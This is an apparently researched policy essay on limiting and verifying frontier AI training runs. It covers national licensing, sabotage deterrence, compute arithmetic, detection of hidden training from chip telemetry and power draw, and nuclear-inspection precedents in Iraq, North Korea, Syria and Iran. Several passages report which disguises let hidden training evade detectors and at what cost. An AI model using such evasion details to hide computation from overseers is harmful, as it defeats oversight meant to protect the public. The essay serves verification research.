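A state can limit training on its own territory without any international body. It can require a licence for each large run, send its own inspectors to the data centre, and use its courts and police to enforce an order to stop. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first. Starting at home leaves room for a treaty later.

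Afina and Lewis suggest borrowing staged releases, audits and risk assessments from the US Food and Drug Administration. As they describe it, the scheme would control the sale of AI products. To limit training, a regulator would have to act sooner, for example by making a developer pause and pass tests each time a training run reached a set amount of compute.

Recent American practice also focuses on finished models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how US officials use export controls to decide which models to allow for public use, which to restrict to approved users, and which to ban. MacCarthy sees China moving towards similar controls. As he describes them, neither country's controls limit the size of a training run. Export controls give officials real but crude power. According to Mint, the US government seemed to make up its rules as it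 went along, and abruptly lifted its ban on one Anthropic model at the end of June 2026 after the company adjusted the model's safety protections.

National control can also concentrate power, so rejecting an international supervisor does not remove that problem. Leicht fears that national control could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, who would then be hard to dislodge.

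National rules protect a country only from its own developers. Mint puts China's best models only months behind America's, and anyone can download most of them. If only the United States stopped training larger models, Chinese developers could soon overtake it, and Americans would still be exposed to failures of Chinese models. A purely national approach therefore depends on trusting other governments to choose similar limits.

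Governments might limit training out of self-interest. If a government expects a dangerous model to harm its own citizens first, it has a good reason to limit training whatever its rivals do, but if it expects the model to give it power over other countries, it has a reason to continue. Which danger is greater depends partly on how well developers can control their models.

### Testing institutes and rival scientists

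National testing institutes could agree on common tests, apply them to models during training and warn one another about bad results. Each government would then decide whether to halt its own developers' training runs. No government would have to give authority to an international body, but each would have to trust the others to report honestly and act on warnings.

Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety. Sharing information about complex technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing something sensitive. Thorough tests of an advanced model would probably raise the same difficulty.

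Rivals have sometimes managed to check each other directly. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that AI planners often confuse the IAEA's work with arms control, in which the parties check one another under rules they have negotiated. A limit on American and Chinese AI training would in some ways be more like arms control than like the IAEA's work.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a close parallel to a compute threshold, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. No international agency supervised it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, and in 1988 each let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with stronger verification. But a sixteen-year delay between signature and entry into force is far too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

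States that can't agree on inspections may settle for banning only what they can detect without them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. A similar AI agreement might restrict the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can see, but not training runs inside existing ones.

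Afina and Lewis would prefer an international agency modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence for governments. Such an agency could help governments agree on whether a limit was needed, though it could not stop a training run.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of restraint that relies on threats, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that fears a rival is close to decisive superiority in AI could spy on the project, sabotage the training run with a cyberattack, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A rival that expects this may decide not to start the project.

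Whether the threat works depends on what the rival hopes to gain. Let V be the value of finishing the run, c its cost, q the probability that sabotage stops it, and L the further damage the rival would suffer from successful sabotage. A purely calculating government would go ahead if

(1 − q)V > c + qL

Suppose V is 100 times the cost of the run. If sabotage would only spoil the run, so that L is zero, it must have a better than 99 per cent chance of success to deter the government. If it would also destroy a data centre worth ten times the cost of the run, a 90 per cent chance is enough. The more valuable governments think superintelligence would be, the more reliable or destructive the sabotage has to be.

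Deterrence doesn't avoid the problem of verification either. A state can't sabotage a forbidden run without knowing that it is under way, and without inspectors it must rely on spies, who may mistake ordinary computing for a dangerous project. An attack can also drive a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret efforts to enrich uranium.

Two proposals that Hatz describes also conflict. MAIM keeps the peace by leaving each side's AI infrastructure open to attack. Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. If the threat of retaliation is credible, sabotage becomes much more dangerous for the attacker, and MAIM becomes somewhat less effective.

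Panda and LaRoche use nuclear history to warn against relying on deterrence. They recall that during the Cuban missile crisis a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, and that nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect a spy plane that had strayed into Soviet airspace. Governments can study how often sabotage succeeds and how often intelligence agencies are wrong. But accepting MAIM also means accepting some risk of war between nuclear powers to prevent a dangerous training run, and people who agree on the probabilities may still disagree about whether that risk is worth taking.

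Threats and inspections could work together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want more transparency about data centres, so that states don't attack harmless ones. An international body could provide it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If AI follows the same course, mutual vulnerability may persuade the leading states to accept a supervisor.

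## What can be verified about a training run, and who must cooperate

To tell whether a developer has exceeded a limit on training compute, an inspector has to find the chips, count them, and work out how fast and for how long they ran during training. Different people hold the evidence for each step. Anyone who can buy satellite images can look for a data centre, but only the developer can supply a full record of what its chips computed.

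### A run of 116 days

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer has 25,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak but achieves only 40 per cent of that, because it spends part of its time waiting for data. The cluster then performs

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations a second

and reaches the limit after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling, the site draws about 35 MW throughout.

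The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an idea of how long an inspection request might take. One member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and must then give them access inside the site within 108 hours. In those five days, the example run would advance by about 4 per cent of the limit. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so nobody knows whether the timetable would hold. If the host state spent a month disputing the request, the run would advance by a quarter of the limit. A request on day 30 would still leave plenty of time, but after a request on day 100 the inspectors might not arrive until the run had finished.

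Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cluster would need only 28 hours.

The total also depends on the 40 per cent utilisation figure. At 30 per cent, 116 days of training comes to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is lawful, but at 50 per cent it comes to 1.25 × 10²⁶, which is not. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates of the run could not tell whether it was lawful.

### Satellite images and electricity records

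Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that these images reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building, while smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10 MW figure rests on one open study, in which a classifier detected every data centre above that size in its sample and none of the smaller ones.

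The example run, at 35 MW, would be well within the range satellites can detect. At the same speed per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would need over nine months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so satellites are fairly well suited to checking a limit of that size. The same site would need only three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller sites that satellites often miss could reach it within weeks. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide, and hidden or dispersed computing lowers confidence in all of them.

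Satellite images can give inspectors a list of sites to ask about, but they don't show what the chips inside a building are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and most of them are not used to train large models.

Electricity records can shorten the list of possible training sites, but the power company has to provide them, usually with its government's permission. A data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It rates power monitoring as deployable now for finding large users of electricity, but as needing more work before it can identify AI training.

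### Chip production and sales records

Tracing chips from the factory through sales records requires cooperation from the chip makers and their governments, not from the developer's host state. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It could place only 15 per cent of the chips in particular buildings, though that project looked just for large sites. So public information is much better for identifying who has chips than for locating them.

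Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 40 clusters like the one in the example, though one owner is unlikely to have them all.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need. An agency could check for undeclared chips by comparing these companies' deliveries with the number of chips that manufacturers declare. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry much like the one in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. The registry would need new rules more than new technology. The paper also proposes chips that stop at a set amount of computation, but admits that such hardware changes are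 not ready.

Paper records are reliable only if the people who fill them in are honest, so someone has to check them against the chips themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an American case in which smugglers used false shipping papers to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, a fifth of the cluster in the example.

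### Declarations and chip counts

The simplest way to find out what is in a data centre is to ask its owner. A declaration could list the site's location, its chips, the network that connects them and the large training runs planned there. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Ansari sees this as proof that such reporting can work, but notes that the United States, the EU and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them.

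Krawec judged the AI equivalents of the IAEA's tools by technical difficulty, the institutions needed, political interest and the time required. Three of the 24 show how differently the comparison can turn out:

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public database of model releases, company statements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra reports by developers on compute use and outside audits | Medium |
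| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

Independent researchers could build the database without asking any government or developer. The IAEA's version collects articles automatically twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting it. A hardware list is no harder to compile, since any well-run data centre has one. Krawec rates the list low because no international body has the power to demand it.

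The IAEA then compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and with what public sources report. An AI agency could do the same, starting with a count. Inspectors need not check every chip. If a site declares 25,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are missing, checking the serial numbers of 300 at random would reveal at least one gap with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

A small team could probably do this in a few days with existing equipment. The operator would have to open the racks, and the host state would have to admit the team. The United States and China matter far more here than other states because, according to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China has about 15 per cent.

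Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by counting them. The one exception is a treaty requirement that chips be switched off, which inspectors can check much more easily than what a working chip is computing.

### Records of what the chips did

Cloud companies already keep billing records of which customer used which chips and for how long. Ansari rates these records as deployable now. They are less useful when a developer owns its data centre, because no separate company keeps the records.

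A chip also reports its own power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training among 152 computing jobs, including 59 training runs disguised as other work. Their method was about 98 per cent accurate, but detected only 43 per cent of training in the hardest disguised case. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so an inspector has to trust the operator not to alter them.

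Inspectors could avoid this problem by bringing their own instruments. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of data, they could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Three of the four disguises hardly helped against a detector trained on other disguises. The fourth reduced detection to between 48 and 88 per cent, but an extra test raised it to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

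*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that learned only what the chip's permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in the test, typically after three seconds. But it depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording is flawed, the detector could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally, so inspectors need trusted access to the chip when they set the system up.

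These two tests each used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than a leading one. Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem in a large data centre. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 25,000 separate monitors would raise about 68,000 a day. A large training run should set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors would have to look for that pattern.

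A single power meter for the whole building would be cheaper and reveal less. Chips in a training run compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training from two readings a second. Most attempts to hide the training failed. The one that worked needed roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result in small experiments. The method would also flag other work with a similar rhythm, and nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre.

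Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone give only a loose bound on total computation, but that re-running the declared work makes the bound much tighter.

### Signed reports from hardware

A chip could instead count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the total came from that chip unaltered. This would come closest to measuring training compute directly.

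The chip maker would have to build in the counter and the key, and the operator would have to leave them working. H100 chips already count operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they are not secure against a determined owner. Ansari places secure counters among the methods that still require research, and he concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

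Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. China might suspect that an American chip reported more to Washington than the treaty allowed, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Separate monitoring devices could help if both sides can examine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would calculate a hash of everything that passed through, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, while the operator kept the data. Later they could choose some fingerprints and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

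The device should make it hard to get a finished model out of the building unnoticed, though it would not stop a secret training run. So far it exists only as a specification, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Installing it would require the operator's help, and using it would require physical monitoring to make sure no other cable led out of the building.

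### Re-running parts of a training record

Yonadav Shavit combined several of these ideas into a three-part scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from Google DeepMind. Software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the run detailed enough to show how it produced the snapshot. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number outside the system.

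An inspector would check the record of a training run by repeating part of the run. A trusted computer can start from one of the developer's saved copies of the model (a checkpoint), use the same data and code to repeat the next stretch of training, and compare its result with the next checkpoint. Small rounding differences build up, so the two will not match exactly and the inspector has to allow some margin of error.

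Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original. Suppose the developer saves 1,000 checkpoints on the way to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the record is false for one in ten of the stretches between them. Rerunning 30 stretches chosen at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one false one. But this would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 87 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. A body with a small cluster would therefore learn of the violation long after the run.

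Re-running confirms that the declared training produced the declared model, but it cannot show that the developer trained nothing else, so Shavit's scheme also needs the snapshots and chip tracking. The method depends almost entirely on the operator, who has the checkpoints, data and code. It is not ready for a treaty, because researchers still have to find reliable ways to detect records designed to pass the test, and the two sides would have to build a cluster they both trusted with a developer's most valuable files.

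### Interviews and whistleblowers

Engineers know what they have been training, and asking them requires no new technology. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If N people know and each has an independent probability p of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each person who knows about a secret training run has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64 per cent for 50 people and 98 per cent for 200. In practice their decisions are not independent, because a developer can choose discreet staff for a secret project and a government can frighten all of them at once.

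An international body cannot easily remove a host state's power over its residents. In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave its inspectors in Iraq the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country. Two months later the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and that all of them would speak only at a government office or with an Iraqi official present. The inspectors had about as much direct authority as an international body can have, but the Iraqi government still had power over the people they wanted to question, because those people had to go on living there.

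### Combining the evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed way to combine these methods. It divides verification into four tasks: checking that the developer's account of its declared models is true, that those models pass the agreed tests, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

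For these tasks, they described six layers of evidence:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, combined with re-running declared work
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. intelligence gathering by states

Satellite images and public information are extras in this scheme. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually give meaningful evidence by itself, so the others could still work if one failed. If six independent layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But the layers are not fully independent. A frightened workforce weakens both interviews and whistleblowing, and a host state that bars inspectors can keep out both kinds of device.

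Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined state could get around the first three layers until much more research is done. The 2026 tests are a start on the third layer. The human layers are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work for AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including this one, and found that the proposals focus most on monitoring known data centres. The two researchers expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first if the limit falls, because small sites are hard to find. The other methods can work at any size once inspectors know where the chips are.

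### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspection conflicts with secrecy. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see that its rival is doing the same. But the access needed to check this can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. Inspection is impossible when one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, which is often the case.

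States have reason to worry that other states will use inspections to spy on them. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services.

The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted work take place in the same building. Daley, who applied the argument to AI in War on the Rocks in August 2026, borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so states can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a factory full of trade secrets to find out which. AI data centres are large, like silos, but like fermenters they can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

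Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold. To check the declarations, inspectors might want to know how the chips are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information could show a rival how quickly the inspected country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. In the example, even a record of power use over 116 days would show when the run started, how often it broke down and when the model was likely to be ready.

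Better technology does not necessarily ease the conflict. Even data from sensors designed to reveal less may become more revealing later, because AI systems keep getting better at drawing conclusions from limited information. A government has to consider what its rival could learn from today's data with the tools available in ten years. Domestic opponents of the agreement can also cite any remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would expose more information.

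Daley proposes separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state verify what the inspectors collected and kept. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device to do this, which would show the operator a copy of every fingerprint the inspectors received. Daley considers it unproven that such a separation can work against a determined government.

Direct authority would put the same secrets at risk as host-state consent, but a state may be willing to accept more intrusive equipment if it can refuse particular visits.

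### Which measurements would direct authority improve?

Direct authority over developers would help most with evidence that the developer holds and could delay, alter or destroy. It would help little with the other verification methods.

| Method | Who must cooperate | What direct authority would change |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody | Nothing |
| Electricity records | Power company, usually its government | Nothing, unless it covers power companies too |
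| Chip sales records | Chip makers and their governments | Nothing, unless it covers chip makers too |
| Declarations | Developer or data-centre owner | Penalties for late or false answers |
| Chip counts | Operator and host state | Faster visits with less warning |
| Workload records and power meters | Operator, and host state for foreign equipment | Quicker access, but no gain in accuracy |
| Signed hardware reports | Chip maker and operator | Little until suitable chips are in use |
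| Re-running | Operator | A right to demand checkpoints, data and code |
| Interviews | Staff, developer and host state | A right to ask, but little protection for those who answer |

The power to order that records be preserved may be the most valuable of these, because a developer can delete a log or a checkpoint in minutes. If the body can issue that order on the day a suspicion arises, and punish the developer for any missing records, inspectors can reconstruct the run even if they arrive a month later. Under consent-based authority, the request would go through a ministry first, and the developer might hear of it before it was legally required to keep the files. A treaty could partly solve this problem by making every host state require developers to keep such records from the start of each large run.

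Faster visits have limited value. In the 116-day run, a delay of a few days matters little if the request is made early. In the 28-hour run, an inspector with direct authority would probably also arrive too late, unless already stationed at the site. Instruments installed in advance would work in both cases, and once the host state has allowed their installation, they can transmit data without further consent. A consent-based treaty that put meters in every large data centre could therefore verify more than a body with direct authority but only a right to visit.

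The choice between host-state consent and direct power makes little difference to whether inspectors can find a secret project at an undeclared site. A body cannot send an order to a developer it has not found, and neither design makes a small data centre easier to recognise from above or brings secure chips to market sooner. If secret projects are the main fear, money spent on intelligence and chip tracking would do more. Direct authority over a developer's records is a real advantage if the fear is that a known company will misreport a run in a known building.

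## What happens when a host state refuses inspection

If a host state keeps inspectors out of the building, meters, chip counts and re-run training records do not help them. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran. All four states had agreed to safeguards before they hid something from inspectors or denied them access.

### Iraq: inspection after defeat

Before 1991, Iraq never had to refuse a special inspection, because the IAEA had too little evidence to ask for one. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists elsewhere on the same site worked on undeclared ways to enrich uranium. The secret work continued for about ten years.

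Iraq's hidden weapons work came to light because the country lost a war. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687. It made a ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection by the IAEA and a new UN commission. With its army beaten and its oil exports under embargo, Iraq had little choice and accepted within days.

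Even then, Iraq did not always let inspectors in, although they had a legal right to enter. In late June, soldiers kept inspectors out of a military site near Fallujah while trucks carried equipment away by another exit. The inspectors followed and photographed the trucks, and soldiers fired over their heads. The pictures showed parts of calutrons, large machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Nine days later, Iraq admitted that it had an enrichment programme.

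In August, in resolution 707, the Council demanded immediate and unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle the inspectors chose. The following month Iraqi officials held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days for refusing to hand back documents about the weapons programme, but the inspectors kept them.

Over the next few years the agency removed Iraq's weapons-usable material and destroyed the plants. No consent-based inspection had achieved anything similar, but an embargo and American air power backed these inspectors. Iraq cooperated less as the Council's unity weakened. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before US and British air strikes, and none returned for nearly four years.

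After inspectors returned to Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and American searches after the war confirmed the agency's finding. Compulsory access can establish the facts, but powerful governments still decide how to respond.

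### North Korea: a false declaration and a refusal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. Inspectors took dust samples at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon, and laboratories worked out when the plutonium in the dust had been separated from spent fuel.

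The method relies on plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

2^(t/14.3) − 1

or 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the plutonium should have given the same date. Instead the samples pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The agency had caught a closed dictatorship in a false declaration within months.

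American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores in North Korea that might reveal how much plutonium the country had actually made. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the IAEA's Board of Governors reported North Korea to the Security Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained.

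North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The next year it unloaded fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of past plutonium production, and the United States considered bombing Yongbyon. The two countries ended the crisis with a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for oil and help with two new power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The two governments postponed the special inspection, which never took place.

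The freeze lasted eight years, until late 2002, when it collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 left the NPT on one day's notice, claiming it had already served the other 89 days of the required notice in 1993. The Board again reported North Korea to the Council, which again imposed no sanctions. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear bomb. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, this time with China's vote.

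### Syria: a referral without a response

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following April the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and Syria then refused to let them return or visit three other sites that might have been connected.

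The agency kept requesting access for almost three years. It never demanded a special inspection, which a government could refuse, as North Korea already had. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

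Syria faced almost no penalty for refusing inspection, though Israel had already destroyed the reactor, before the International Atomic Energy Agency knew what the building was. In June 2025, 17 years after inspectors first visited, the new government that had replaced Bashar al-Assad promised them access to the suspected sites.

### Iran: access in stages, then almost none

The Board of Governors has reported Iran to the Security Council twice. An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the first report followed in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for the sanctions. The sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted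 closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later stopped observing its limits.

Iran withdrew access gradually. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring in the 2015 nuclear deal. In 2022 it removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras. In 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allowed. The agency could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so each loss of access looked smaller than an outright refusal. In June 2025 a United Nations official told the Security Council that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's total stock of enriched uranium since February 2021.

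On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Iran's uranium stocks* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports that the Board did so because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material at several undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran then suspended cooperation under a parliamentary law, citing safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

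By the agency's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the strikes. Since a significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, this was

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

significant quantities, or enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, as Graham and Murphy (2026), in *Standoff with Iran over inspections cannot go on forever, IAEA chief says*, point out. By December 2026 they had not checked it for about 18 months. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, but nobody outside Iran can say how much survived in all.

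Several attempts to restore access failed. In September 2025 Iran and the agency signed new arrangements in Cairo. Iran's Supreme National Security Council warned that further hostile measures would end them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* reports that Iran declared the arrangements void when UN sanctions returned later that month. The penalty thus reduced the inspectors' access, which it was supposed to increase.

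Even so, by January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that the attackers had not bombed, but none of the three main sites that were bombed. A second war began on 28 February. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its uranium, and WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, promising that inspections were "going to happen". But according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in September and got no access to other facilities. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that declared material had been diverted.

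The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Board of Governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", the Arms Control Association reports. That may be true of some buildings, but it does not explain why Iran has not accounted for its uranium on paper, or the failures the Board found before the bombing. Iran's better argument is that a government has a strong reason to keep inspectors out if it thinks their reports will help an enemy choose targets.

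At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to attacked sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*. In early December, Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake* reported that peace talks had been deadlocked for months and that the United States had a naval blockade on Iranian ports.

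### Months and years of delay

| Case | Time before the Board reported the state to the Council | Time from that report to Council sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 51 days after the inspection request | 13½ years |
| Syria | About 3 years after the only visit | None imposed |
| Iran, first case | 3½ years after the exposure of Natanz | 10 months |
| Iran, second case | About 7 years after cooperation problems began in 2019 | No new sanctions by December 2026 |

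North Korea's case moved fastest because inspectors had laboratory evidence and the government refused one specific request. Iran's second case took so long partly because governments preferred to keep negotiating. Grossi told Graham and Murphy that he was using "diplomatic prudence". Even after the June 2025 finding, the Board waited 15 months before reporting Iran to the Council.

Nuclear disputes sometimes leave time to negotiate. Brundage notes that the 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from a bomb, but that the equivalent interval for some dangerous AI work might be hours or less. Even a delay of 51 days, as in the North Korean case, would last for 44 per cent of a 116-day training run.

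A treaty on training runs could shorten the delay by setting the consequences of a refusal in advance. If a host state turned inspectors away, its developer would have to pause the run at once, and other members would stop supplying chips until the inspectors got in. A government determined to cheat would ignore the order to pause, but it could not stop foreign suppliers from withholding chips, and it would gain less by arguing over the inspectors' visas.

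### Governments that let inspectors in

Refusals attract far more attention than uneventful inspections. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that IAEA inspectors had worked at more than 1,400 facilities the previous year and that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

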